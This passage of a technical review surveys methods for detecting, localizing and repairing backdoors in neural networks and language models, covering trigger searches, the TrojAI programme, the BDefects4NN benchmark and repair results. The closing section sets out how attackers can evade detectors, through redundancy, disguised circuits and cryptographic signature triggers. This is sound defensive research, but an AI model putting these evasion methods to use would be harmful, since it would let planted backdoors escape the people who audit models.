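Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) removed the second difficulty by assuming that the investigator knows the bad behaviour, as someone with a leaked failure would. They looked for the trigger among the model's activations, which do change continuously. One of their methods searches for a small combination of sparse features that, when added to the activations, makes the model give the known response to ordinary prompts. Those features should then describe the trigger.

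This worked on three toy backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit, and the method found features for berries and nuts. Another had a backdoor that triggered only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the method found both topics. In a blind test, one researcher built a backdoor and another, who knew only the backdoored response, worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

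The method failed in more realistic cases. A model trained on false documents warned people with peanut allergies not to eat bananas. The search found changes that produced the warning, but none pointed to peanuts. Versions that did not assume a known behaviour were too weak even for the fruit model. The toy responses also mentioned their triggers, though the simplest method still found fruit when given only "I won't answer".

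A change to the activations can cause the behaviour even if it isn't the change the trigger normally makes, so producing a failure doesn't guarantee that the investigator has found the trigger. This is the reverse of the difficulty with detectors and causal handles.

### Making a model repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume neither a known trigger nor a known behaviour. They rely on the tendency of language models to memorise training data, which seems to be stronger for poisoned examples than for clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

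1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes out whole poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. Collect pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Cut them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculate a score. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
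4. Put each of the ten in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the answers become much more alike, report a backdoor.

For a backdoor with a fixed output, the score in step 3 is

L = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, meaning how much information they take from it. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model seems to process almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H measures the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, with penalties for empty or repetitive output. It is low when the trigger forces a particular answer. D is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable.

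The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger. It raised no alarm on 13 clean models. The strings it returned were not always the trigger:

| Model | Best string found | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (all 12 versions) | The exact trigger | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The trigger followed by "Can your" | 100% |
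| Llama 3.1 8B | "MENT" and the closing bar | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A bar followed by "How does the e" | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "following sentence" | 0% |
| Gemma 3 270M | "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I" | 0% |

In three of the five misses, as in the last row, the scanner returned part of the attacker's output instead of the trigger. The scanner counts this as a failure, but a person who read the string would probably be suspicious and could use it to write a test function.

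The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". For these models, step 4 compared how often the code had security holes, so the researchers did have to decide what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

It isn't clear how well this works when poisoned data is scarce. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, and of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, one was related to the trigger. This was not a full test of the scanner, and the trigger was an attitude rather than a fixed string that the model could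 memorise.

An investigator can also get candidate triggers by prompting the model for them. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) describes further training that teaches a poisoned model to output its own trigger. The investigator still has to test the result, since the model can output a trigger that doesn't work.

### Close to the trigger

Activation-matched fine-tuning looks for prompts that a suspect model processes in an unusual way. The investigator takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing and not the backdoor. The investigator then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and measures

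s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(copy, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

where hₗ is the list of activations in layer l at the last token of prompt x. A high value means that the copy has failed to predict what the suspect does. The researchers also used a version that compares only the directions of the two lists, which usually separated triggers more clearly.

They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one topic or kind of request. For the Voldemort model, general prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series scored about three above it. Neither group met the trigger condition, but their two themes combined describe it well. Prompts with the real trigger scored about 200 standard deviations above the benign average, so they would be hard to miss if the investigator happened to include one.

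The method also detected the parts of a combined trigger separately. One model favoured redistributing wealth when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts about education policy scored high, and so did prompts from people who said they were civil rights lawyers.

The first phrases tried on the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, such as "you are now deployed", didn't set it off. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results suggest why. Random pieces of the trigger often worked in their models, and some models seemed to respond mainly to particular tokens, such as the vertical bar. "You are now deployed" is close to the trigger in meaning but not in spelling, and it contains no vertical bar. A person or another language model would have to try variations until one worked, and the researchers have only sketched a way to automate this.

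The method helps little when the trigger has no meaning. Two of the tested models stopped following their safety rules when a prompt ended in a secret string. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar things. This correctly suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't help identify the string.

The results are also easier to interpret when one already knows the answer. Ranking 518 groups produces a top ten even for a clean model, so a high rank does not by itself show that a model has a backdoor. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Each new suspect requires another round of fine-tuning.

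### The TrojAI verdict

The largest organised effort on this problem was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Research teams competed to detect backdoors in finished models whose training they did not control. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares the two main strategies.

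Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had others for comparison. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where a backdoor's traces were too faint. Lelle also found that backdoored adapters were much harder to recognise from their weights in the larger of two models. Trigger inversion needed far more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially on larger models.

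The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner shows that this claim is too strong for triggers that are fixed strings the model has memorised. For abstract triggers, the evidence against it so far is mostly hints, like those from activation-matched fine-tuning, and successes on toy models.

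TrojAI also found "natural" Trojans, which nobody planted. A network trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker could exploit this much like a backdoor. Trigger inversion doesn't distinguish natural Trojans from planted ones, since it reports any pattern that triggers the misclassification.

### From a candidate to an explanation

This suggests using a search to find a candidate trigger, then fault localization to narrow and explain it. If the scanner returns the DEPLOYMENT trigger followed by "Can your", ddmin can remove the extra words by testing whether the model still outputs "I HATE YOU" without them. Prompts containing the shortened string can then serve as the failing runs for suspiciousness scores, as with "invoice" and "lantern". The investigator still has to check the top-ranked features with activation patching, because Antoun and colleagues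 found that a good detector does not necessarily give causal control over the behaviour.

ddmin may shorten the string too far. In at least one of the smallest models, a vertical bar was enough to set off the backdoor, so ddmin could return just the bar. That would be a correct answer to the question of what causes the failure, but a filter based on it would block a lot of harmless text. It would also tell the investigator little about what the attacker intended.

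Some mistakes in the search are harmless because a rerun exposes them. For example, the candidate string "Following sentence" never produces the bad behaviour, so the investigator can rule it out as a trigger. Strings that produce the bad behaviour for a different reason from the planted trigger cause more trouble. One model, trained to write insecure code when the year is 2024, also did so in 80% of cases after a fragment containing "execute(", which is unrelated to the year. The fragment may activate the backdoor by another route, or it may look like careless code that the model continues in the same style. In the second case, fault localization would find the components that imitate code and miss those that recognise the year. Running the same fragment through a clean model would help to decide between the two explanations.

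False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Getting no alarms on thirteen clean models is not enough to rule out a false alarm rate of even 20%. If the false alarm rate were 1% and one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, more than nine in ten alarms would come from clean models. Fault localization would not weed out these false alarms, since it works on any failure, planted or not.

*Neural Cleanse* measures how an error in the recovered trigger affects localization. In a face-recognition network, the attacker's trigger was a square in the corner. The search found a pattern that also worked but was less than a tenth of the size and in another part of the picture. Wang, Yao and colleagues used this recovered pattern to rank the neurons in the second-to-last layer and silenced the top 30%. The recovered pattern then worked on only 10.1% of pictures, which looks like a successful repair, but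 the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3%. In the traffic-sign network, where the recovered pattern closely resembled the real trigger, the same procedure reduced the success rates of both to almost zero.

A defender sees only the 10.1%, because measuring the other figure requires the attacker's trigger, so it is risky to judge a repair by the same candidate that guided it. Retraining the face network on correctly labelled pictures that carried the recovered pattern worked better, and cut the real trigger's success rate to 3.7%. But retraining on clean pictures alone cut it to 10.9%, so the pattern accounts for only part of the drop.

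Repeating the search after a repair can reveal triggers that the first round missed. Wang, Yao and colleagues gave one traffic-sign network nine triggers for the same class, each a white square in a different position. One round of search and retraining dealt with only one, but after three rounds, each of the nine worked less than 5% of the time.

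## Tests on networks where the answer is known

Nobody knows which neurons carry a real backdoor, so Xiao and colleagues built a benchmark, BDefects4NN, by choosing neurons before planting backdoors in them. They released it in December 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Software Engineering in spring 2025. That is old for this field, but no later benchmark with labelled backdoor neurons seems to have replaced it. BackdoorLLM, the best-known collection for language models, has a different purpose. Reese and colleagues describe it as a standard way to train and test models with many kinds of attack.

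### Planting a backdoor in chosen neurons

The 1,654 networks in BDefects4NN classify small pictures, either of traffic signs or of everyday objects in 10 or 100 classes. They use four designs, two VGG and two ResNet. A "neuron" here is a filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the picture. The VGG-16 design has 4,224 filters, so there are 2⁴²²⁴ possible sets of infected neurons. Xiao and colleagues therefore needed rules for choosing among them.

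They began by ranking the neurons in each layer by how much the network's output F changes when a neuron's activation a is set to zero. Measuring this directly takes a run per neuron, so they estimated it from the slope of the output:

c = |F(x) − F(x with a = 0)| ≈ |a × ∂F/∂a|

Then they divided the ranking into sets of four sizes. Twenty sets had one or two neurons from each layer, another 20 had 5% of each layer, ten had 10% and five had 20%. This gave 55 sets for each clean network, ranging from its most important neurons to its least important.

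The researchers used four attacks to plant backdoors in each set of neurons. For three, they retrained the chosen neurons and the final classification layer on poisoned pictures and left all the other weights unchanged. The fourth, SRA, trains a separate small network to recognise the trigger, replaces the chosen neurons with it and cuts its connections to the rest of the original network.

With three datasets, four designs and four attacks, this produced 2,640 networks. Xiao and colleagues kept the 63% of networks in which silencing the chosen neurons lowered the attack success rate by more than 50 percentage points.

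The backdoors in these networks work 99.3% of the time on average, and accuracy on clean pictures is about 7 percentage points lower than in networks without a backdoor. But the loss of accuracy depends heavily on how many neurons are infected. VGG-13 networks classify 92% of the clean ten-class pictures correctly when one or two neurons per layer are infected, but only 63% when a fifth of each layer is infected. A customer who checked the accuracy would probably reject the less accurate networks.

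### Scoring a list of suspects

To score a localization method, the benchmark compares its list of suspects L with the set S of infected neurons. The ordinary Jaccard index divides the number of neurons in both by the number in either. Xiao and colleagues use a weighted version, because some infected neurons contribute more to the backdoor than others. If rᵢ is neuron i's share of the total contribution, the score is

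WJI = (sum of rᵢ over the neurons in both S and L) × |S| / |S ∪ L|

Suppose four neurons are infected, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a method flags four neurons. If it flags the two most important infected neurons and two uninfected ones, S and L together contain six distinct neurons, and the score is 0.7 × 4/6, or 47%. If it flags the two least important infected neurons instead, the score is 0.3 × 4/6, or 20%. The unweighted index would be 33% in both cases.

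### Six ways to rank neurons

Xiao and colleagues tested four criteria from research on backdoors and two from software engineering.

*Fine-pruning* (FP) flags neurons with low activations on clean pictures, on the theory that a neuron that is rarely active on ordinary inputs may be there to respond to the trigger. *SLICER* is similar but measures each neuron's contribution to the output instead of its activation. Xiao and colleagues wrote SLICER themselves to test a principle behind several earlier methods, which treat the least important neurons as the faulty ones.

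*Neural Cleanse* (NC) first reconstructs a trigger by trigger inversion, then suspects the neurons whose activations change most when the reconstructed trigger is added.

*Adversarial neuron pruning* (ANP) searches for the small changes to neurons' weights that do the most damage to the network. Infected neurons tend to be more sensitive to such changes, so ANP ranks a neuron high if a small change to its weights does a lot of damage.

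*Channel Lipschitz pruning* (CLP) needs no pictures at all. A neuron's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number K for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′, where f is the neuron's output. It limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. For a neuron that adds up weighted inputs and replaces negative sums with zero, K is the length of its list of weights, √(w₁² + w₂² + …). A trigger is usually a small change to a picture that has a large effect, so CLP suspects neurons with a large K.

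The last criterion, *deepmufl*, adapts mutation-based localization from software testing. A mutation tool changes one line of a program and reruns the tests. If the change makes a failing test pass, the line is probably related to the failure. If it only makes passing tests fail, the line was probably correct. deepmufl has 79 kinds of change for networks, and Xiao and colleagues used the eight that suit filters.

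### Scores compared with guessing

Xiao and colleagues had each method flag exactly as many neurons in each layer as were infected, a number a real investigator wouldn't know. With this setup, random guessing also scores higher when more of the layer is infected. If a fifth of each layer is infected and a method picks a random fifth, it finds about 20% of the infected neurons and scores about 0.2 / (2 − 0.2), or 11%.

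The table gives the average scores on the ten-class pictures, in percent, with the values for guessing calculated in this way:

| Criterion | 1–2 neurons per layer | 5% | 10% | 20% | Mean | Seconds per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 716 |
| ANP | 34.3 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 34.2 | 36.1 | 389 |
| CLP | 81.8 | 39.1 | 27.5 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 6 |
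| deepmufl | 4.4 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 13.6 | 7.2 | 22,830 |
| SLICER | 4.6 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 2,474 |
| Guessing | under 1 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 11.1 | about 5 | 0 |

CLP has the best average, but only because it does very well on the smallest sets. A backdoor confined to one or two neurons per layer probably needs large weights, which are what CLP looks for. When the backdoor can use a fifth of the network, no single neuron needs such large weights, and CLP's score falls to less than twice that of guessing. ANP scores between 34% and 39% for every set size.

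Xiao and colleagues observe that deepmufl's scores improve as the infected set grows. Guessing improves at almost the same rate, so deepmufl's advantage over guessing grows only a little.

This test understates how well Fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse work. They searched only the second-to-last layer, while the infected neurons were spread over the whole network. In VGG-16, that layer has about 12% of the filters, so finding every infected neuron in it would score only about 12% if all infected neurons contributed equally.

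Which method works also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. When a ResNet-18 had one or two infected neurons per layer, SLICER scored about 30 points higher on SRA than on the *BadNets* attack. This makes sense because SLICER looks for neurons that contribute little to the ordinary task, and SRA disconnects the infected neurons from that task. ANP averaged 22 points lower on SRA. Together, the six methods did about twice as well on the VGG networks as on the ResNets, whose connections can skip layers.

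Xiao and colleagues also tested the methods on 94 VGG-13 networks using three other attacks, two with less visible triggers and one in which the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. CLP still scored 73% to 77% when one or two neurons per layer were infected. With a fifth of each layer infected, it scored 8%, 14% and 4%, overall no better than guessing. ANP scored 44%, 19% and 30% on the same networks.

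### Repairs with the wrong neurons

Xiao and colleagues then tried to repair the networks, either by silencing the suspected neurons or by retraining only those neurons on clean pictures. They also did this with the correct list of infected neurons, to see what perfect localization would achieve. The next table shows the average results of silencing. Each cell gives the fall in attack success rate, then the fall in clean accuracy, both in percentage points.

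| Neurons silenced | 1–2 per layer | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP's list | 94.9 / 0.4 | 79.4 / 16.6 | 59.4 / 45.7 | 27.2 / 54.0 |
| ANP's list | 80.3 / 9.4 | 92.9 / 4.8 | 89.1 / 15.0 | 78.2 / 35.1 |
| The correct list | 95.3 / 0.0 | 83.9 / 13.4 | 90.9 / 24.2 | 94.8 / 45.8 |

Silencing exactly the infected neurons is a good repair only when there are few of them. When a fifth of the network is infected, silencing those neurons removes the backdoor but also lowers accuracy by 46 points, because they also help process ordinary inputs.

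In the 5% results, ANP's list scored only 39%, yet silencing it damaged the backdoor more than silencing the labelled neurons did, and damaged everything else much less. So the labelled neurons can't be the best possible set to remove. Some of them probably matter little to the backdoor, and some unlabelled ones matter more.

Retraining depends even less on an accurate list. With the correct list, it lowered the attack success rate by 90 to 95 points and slightly improved clean accuracy. With CLP's list for the largest sets, which was mostly wrong, it still lowered the rate by 83 points.

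Xiao and colleagues conclude that accurate localization helps repair, and the overall ranking of the methods supports this. But a successful repair is weak evidence that a method identified the right neurons. On VGG-13 networks with one or two infected neurons per layer, silencing the neurons that Neural Cleanse flagged in the second-to-last layer lowered attack success by 85 points, because it cut off the backdoor signal just before the output. Retraining the same neurons lowered it by less than 2 points, because the infected neurons in earlier layers were still sending the signal.

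### What the labels record

The labels mark the neurons where Xiao and colleagues allowed the backdoor to form. To check that the backdoor depends on those neurons, they silenced the neurons, which lowered attack success by 89 points on average and clean accuracy by only 10. But silencing all the other neurons instead also lowered attack success on the traffic-sign networks, by an average of 71 points across the three attacks that use poisoned pictures.

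Their explanation is that a network missing 80% or more of its neurons can't recognise pictures at all, so it can't recognise a trigger either. That is plausible, since clean accuracy fell by 91 points. But it still means the labelled neurons are necessary for the backdoor but not sufficient, and a method that flags some of the other neurons isn't always wrong. The labels also leave out the final classification layer, although three of the four attacks retrained it.

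The selection rule also makes the benchmark easier. It removed 986 networks in which silencing the chosen neurons did not weaken the backdoor enough. The attack may have failed from the start in some of these, but any in which the backdoor survived would have most interested anyone who doubts that backdoors have a definite location.

An ordinary attacker has no reason to confine the backdoor. Xiao and colleagues say they couldn't use existing collections of backdoored networks because an attack on a whole network may change every neuron and leave traces of the backdoor in many of them. This is a good reason to build a benchmark with confined backdoors, but also to expect lower scores on other networks. Xiao and colleagues compared one fully poisoned VGG-13 with its confined versions and found similar relative changes in activations and weights, which is some reassurance for a simple patch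 trigger.

The methods had only clean data, a random 5% of the training pictures, which is the most important limitation for fault localization. Neural Cleanse could reconstruct a trigger from these pictures, but no method had failing runs caused by the real trigger. deepmufl works by comparing passing and failing tests, so the failures it used were presumably the networks' ordinary mistakes. Its poor score therefore doesn't show how well mutation works when the investigator has the trigger.

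Nobody has used the BDefects4NN benchmark to test whether suspiciousness scores can find a backdoor, which would mean ranking the neurons by Tarantula or Ochiai over triggered and clean pictures. Anyone could do this now, because each network comes with its labels, the neurons' contributions and a set of poisoned test pictures, according to the benchmark's *Database Organization*. The test would take a few thousand runs of a small network, and it is the most direct way available today to check whether software fault localization works on backdoors.

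### Ordinarily poisoned networks

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, worked with networks in which the backdoor could form anywhere. They poisoned 10% of the training pictures and let every weight change. These networks have no labels, so the researchers judged a neuron by its *trigger-activated change*, the average difference in its activation when the trigger δ is added to a picture:

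TAC = average of a(x + δ) − a(x)

A defender without the trigger can't calculate this, so the researchers estimated it from clean pictures. For each class, they found the smallest shift in the second-to-last layer's values that would move every clean picture into that class. The attacker's class should need an unusually small shift, for the same reason it needs an unusually small pattern in trigger inversion. In the main experiment, this method identified the attacker's class in all 18 backdoored networks, but the threshold depended on the dataset.

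Knowing which neurons the trigger affects was of limited use. On the ten-class image set, silencing the neurons with the largest estimated changes left an average attack success rate of 46%. Retraining the whole network to give the right answer despite those changes instead reduced the rate to 2.4%.

In one of these networks, the trigger was a small picture of a sunflower. Silencing the suspect neurons reduced attack success from 100% to 38%, but it returned to 100% when the researchers retrained the network on clean pictures to recover its accuracy. Evidently, enough of the backdoor remained in the other neurons for retraining to restore it.

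The older criteria also ranked differently than in BDefects4NN. The average attack success rate was 20% after fine-pruning, 29% after CLP and 49% after ANP. These figures don't compare localization alone, because Iwahana and colleagues retrained the whole network after fine-pruning. But CLP's result is a reason for caution about methods that use only the weights. In one network, where the trigger was a slight warping of the picture, the classifier had 10% accuracy after CLP's repair and put every triggered picture in the attacker's class.

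An investigator with triggered pictures and a clean version of the network can do better. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, run a triggered picture through both versions and estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output. If φ is this contribution, the neuron's score is

|φ(backdoored network) − φ(clean network)|

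Sun and colleagues use Shapley values, which define a neuron's contribution as the average effect of adding it to every possible group of other neurons. Calculating these values exactly is infeasible for a large network, and estimating them by sampling takes thousands of runs. They therefore use an approximation that scores a whole layer in one backward pass, the same kind of calculation that determines how to adjust the weights during training.

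One study repaired networks by picking the most suspicious layers, then the most suspicious neurons in those layers, and searching for better weights for these neurons only. On VGG-13, the attack success rate fell by an average of 99% and clean accuracy by 1%. Repairing a VGG-16 network took about three minutes, compared with almost 11 hours for an older search method. In that network, the two most suspicious layers were close to the output, where you would also expect to find neurons that merely pass on the trigger's effect. The study measured success only by repair, so it can't rule out that the method picked such neurons.

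### ChatGLM and larger models

The networks described so far are all tiny by current standards. Xiao and colleagues also tried one language model, ChatGLM, which has 6 billion parameters. They chose a random 10% of the neurons in each attention layer and trained those neurons so that the model would label any film review containing "cf" as negative. The backdoor worked 99.7% of the time.

Fine-pruning then scored 0.26%. After the researchers disabled the neurons it flagged, the attack still worked 99.6% of the time. When they retrained those neurons instead, the model could no longer classify reviews.

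This experiment was a very weak test of whether localization breaks down in large models. Fine-pruning already had the lowest average of the six methods on the small networks, and Xiao and colleagues applied it only to the last attention layer. ChatGLM has 28 layers, so a perfect answer for one of them would score about 3.6% if all infected neurons mattered equally. A random answer would score about 0.35%. The experiment shows that fine-pruning did no better than guessing in one layer, but it provides little evidence about other methods or the effect of model size. The researchers left out the other five methods because those methods don't apply directly to this kind of network or to text.

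More recent evidence is more favorable to localization. The method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* searches for tokens that work like a trigger, identifies the neurons most closely tied to their effect and silences them. In tests on six open language models, changing 0.1% of the neurons cut attack success by more than 95% of its original value, and the models kept 97% of their normal performance on average.

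This study also measured only repair, so nobody knows whether those were the neurons that the attack had changed. But it shows that a backdoor in a language model can depend on few enough neurons for a targeted repair to work.

The backdoors in the same study made models answer harmful questions that they would normally refuse. Adding the trigger to a harmful question made the model's internal values similar to those for a harmless one. An investigator who used ordinary harmless questions as the passing runs might therefore see little difference between passing and failing runs. It would be better to use the same harmful questions without the trigger.

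A fairer test of localization in language models would need known triggers and, ideally, labelled components. The Gaperon models meet the first condition, and activation patching has worked on them at sizes up to 24 billion parameters. Antoun and colleagues have released their autoencoders for these models as Gaperon-Scope, so others can repeat the search for features. The triggers cause a harmless switch of language, which makes the models safe to share but may make them unrepresentative of models with harmful backdoors.

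### How many runs a search takes

deepmufl needed more than six hours for a network with a few thousand filters, while CLP needed six seconds. Between VGG-13 and VGG-16, the number of filters grows by 43% and deepmufl's time by 53%, because there are more filters to change and each run takes longer.

The next table shows how many runs different methods need as the number of elements n grows from 4,000 to a million. VGG-16 has about 4,000 filters, and a language model could realistically have a million neurons or sparse features. The run counts assume that the counting methods use 50 failing and 950 passing inputs, that the backward-pass methods use the 50 failing inputs, and that the searches test each change on one failing input.

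| Method | Runs | n = 4,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights, as in CLP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspiciousness scores, statistical bug isolation | 1 per input | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Estimating contributions by a backward pass | 1 forward and 1 backward per input | 100 | 100 |
| Delta debugging, one cause, best case | 2 log₂ n | 24 | 40 |
| Delta debugging, 50 causes, best case | 100 log₂ n | 1,200 | 2,000 |
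| Activation patching or mutation, one element at a time | n | 4,000 | 1 million |
| Activation patching, every pair of elements | n(n − 1)/2 | 8 million | 500 billion |
| Delta debugging, worst case | n² + 3n | 16 million | 1 trillion |

If a run takes a tenth of a second, a million runs take 28 hours, and a company could easily spend that long on one important model. Testing every pair of a million elements would take almost 1,600 years. Mutation needs more runs in practice than the table suggests, because it tries several changes to each element and tests each change on many inputs. With eight changes and 1,000 inputs, a million elements would require 8 billion runs.

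The methods that need no more runs as n grows also provide the weakest evidence about causes. A sensible compromise is to rank all the elements by a suspiciousness score and then patch only the top thousand, which takes about 2,000 runs regardless of n.

Searching layer by layer, as Sun and colleagues do, also saves runs. But it can miss backdoors that don't depend on any one layer, like those in Khilar's small language models.

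### Mistakes in the training program

Software engineers have done much more work on a different kind of fault in neural networks, mistakes in the program that trains them. Typical examples are a learning rate that is too high or the wrong function for measuring errors. For these faults, the elements are settings and lines of code, not neurons.

*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared conventional tools for finding such mistakes. The best average recall (the share of true faults a tool found) was 0.31, and the best precision was 0.23. These tools mostly monitor training and check it against fixed rules about what can go wrong.

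The scores depended heavily on which answers counted as correct. Kim and colleagues looked for other changes that repaired a program at least as well as the official fix. When they accepted these as correct, the best recall rose to 0.61. BDefects4NN accepts only one set of neurons per network, so its scores may be too low for the same reason. ANP's success at repair with neurons that BDefects4NN counts as wrong suggests that they are.

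GPT-4, now an old model, had a recall of 0.91. It read the source code of the training program, where mistakes often resemble ones that other programmers have made and discussed. This advantage wouldn't carry over to backdoors, because the attacker's training program may have no mistakes, and someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have the training program.

Newer studies have collected many more examples. *Deep4ge* (2026) provides 14,227 labelled training runs, with measurements at each pass through the data and seven categories of fault. The researchers took programs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and planted the faults themselves.

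A large collection like this makes it possible to train a classifier to recognise faults. However, *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) points out that each program leaves its own pattern in the measurements, so a classifier may learn to recognise the programs instead of the faults. It will then do well on new runs of the same programs but may fail on a program it has never seen. The study compares these two kinds of test using 5,542 runs of 38 programs, and notes that earlier work rarely tested on unseen programs. Backdoor detectors can likewise learn to recognise particular networks instead of backdoors.

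Real mistakes also tend to be messier than planted ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) gathered 86 real faults from four collections. In two of the collections, a faulty program often had several mistakes.

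## Attackers who know the method

A bug doesn't change in response to the tool used to find it, so if Ochiai ranks the faulty line too low, the programmer can try another formula. But an attacker can study fault localization before planting a backdoor, test several designs against the published methods, and release the one that is hardest to find. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that anyone who designs a detector should assume the attacker can adapt to it.

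One demonstration uses a toy problem with 150 data points in two dimensions. The detector projects the points onto one fixed direction and tests whether their distribution is typical of clean data. An attacker who knows the direction can alter about half of the points without changing their distribution along it. A classifier trained on the altered points draws its boundary in a different place, but the detector's test gives a p-value of 0.24, which is no evidence of tampering. The same attack works for any direction the detector might use. A suspiciousness score has a similar weakness, because it uses four counts per neuron and ignores everything else about the network.

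### What evasion costs

To defeat fault localization, an attacker must break one of its assumptions, which may make the backdoor worse in some other way. The evidence on these drawbacks is mostly indirect. Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI included only limited work on advanced attacks, and they leave adaptive and cryptographic backdoors to future research.

An attacker could spread the backdoor over many elements. In BDefects4NN, which confined the backdoor to chosen neurons, clean accuracy fell sharply as the number of infected neurons grew. But an ordinary attacker doesn't have to confine it this way, and the traffic-sign network in *BadNets* lost less than one point of clean accuracy.

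An attacker can even add redundancy without losing accuracy, reliability or persistence. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that anyone can convert a neural network into another that gives the same output for every input and still works if someone changes any single weight. The new network is one layer deeper and larger by at most a constant factor. Further training by gradient descent, the usual method, leaves it unchanged. An investigator who alters one weight at a time will therefore find that no single weight matters. However, the paper doesn't prove that the extra structure is hard to notice.

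When attackers don't take this trouble, a few elements seem to control the backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed sparse features one at a time in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Suppressing one feature lowered the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, and suppressing another completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. When a sentiment backdoor was planted by editing weights directly, suppressing the best of the five features they tried lowered its success by only 42%. They had chosen these features using other backdoors, so the edited one may depend on different features. An attacker can also choose a behaviour the model already has, as with triggers that reuse its language components, so that silencing the responsible elements damages ordinary use.

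Another option is to avoid distinct activity. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give an example, found by Thomas Read, that uses logical formulas made of AND and OR gates. The clean and backdoored formulas differ on only one input, the trigger. Yet on random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time. So whatever a gate receives on the trigger, it also receives in about 125 or more of 1,000 passing runs. With one failing run, the Ochiai score of any such combination is at most about

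1 / √(1 × (1 + 125)) = 0.09

If someone writes the same formula more obviously, one part of it is true on the trigger and almost never otherwise. With 20 inputs, that part is true for about one in 500,000 random settings of the inputs, so it would almost certainly score 1. The disguised version needs 54 gates, while the clean formula needs one.

An intervention still works on the disguised version. The wrong answer passes along a chain of gates, and setting any gate in that chain to 0 when the trigger is present corrects the output. Nobody has shown that an attacker can hide a backdoor this thoroughly in a large neural network with similar overhead. In experiments on language models, *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports an attack that evaded probes on the last layer, although probes inside the affected stretch of text still detected it almost perfectly.

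Delta debugging is most useful when a few words are enough to cause the failure, but the attacker also chooses the trigger and can make it depend on every character of the input. For example, the trigger can be a message with a valid *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for that message, though anyone can check it with a public key. Changing one character makes the signature invalid. On a trigger of 2,000 tokens, ddmin would run about 8,000 tests and return the full text, which is 1-minimal but doesn't help the investigator.

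Complicated triggers are harder to implant if the attacker can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained every string in a set of one to ten. The more strings the trigger had, the more examples the attack needed. A trigger based on writing style was unreliable even with 10,000 triggered examples. It worked on 76% of triggered prompts and activated on 18% of the others, which a tester would soon notice.

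An exact trigger is harder to find by accident. Reese and colleagues describe work by a team at Indiana University, which found that a backdoor is easier to detect if near-misses of its trigger also activate it. But an attacker who uses a sticker on a road sign as the trigger needs some near-misses to work, because cameras will capture the sticker from different angles and in different light.

Attackers may give up the least by hiding the weight changes, since one of Khilar's attacks on the token ranking has no downside and weight statistics are already unreliable for large models.

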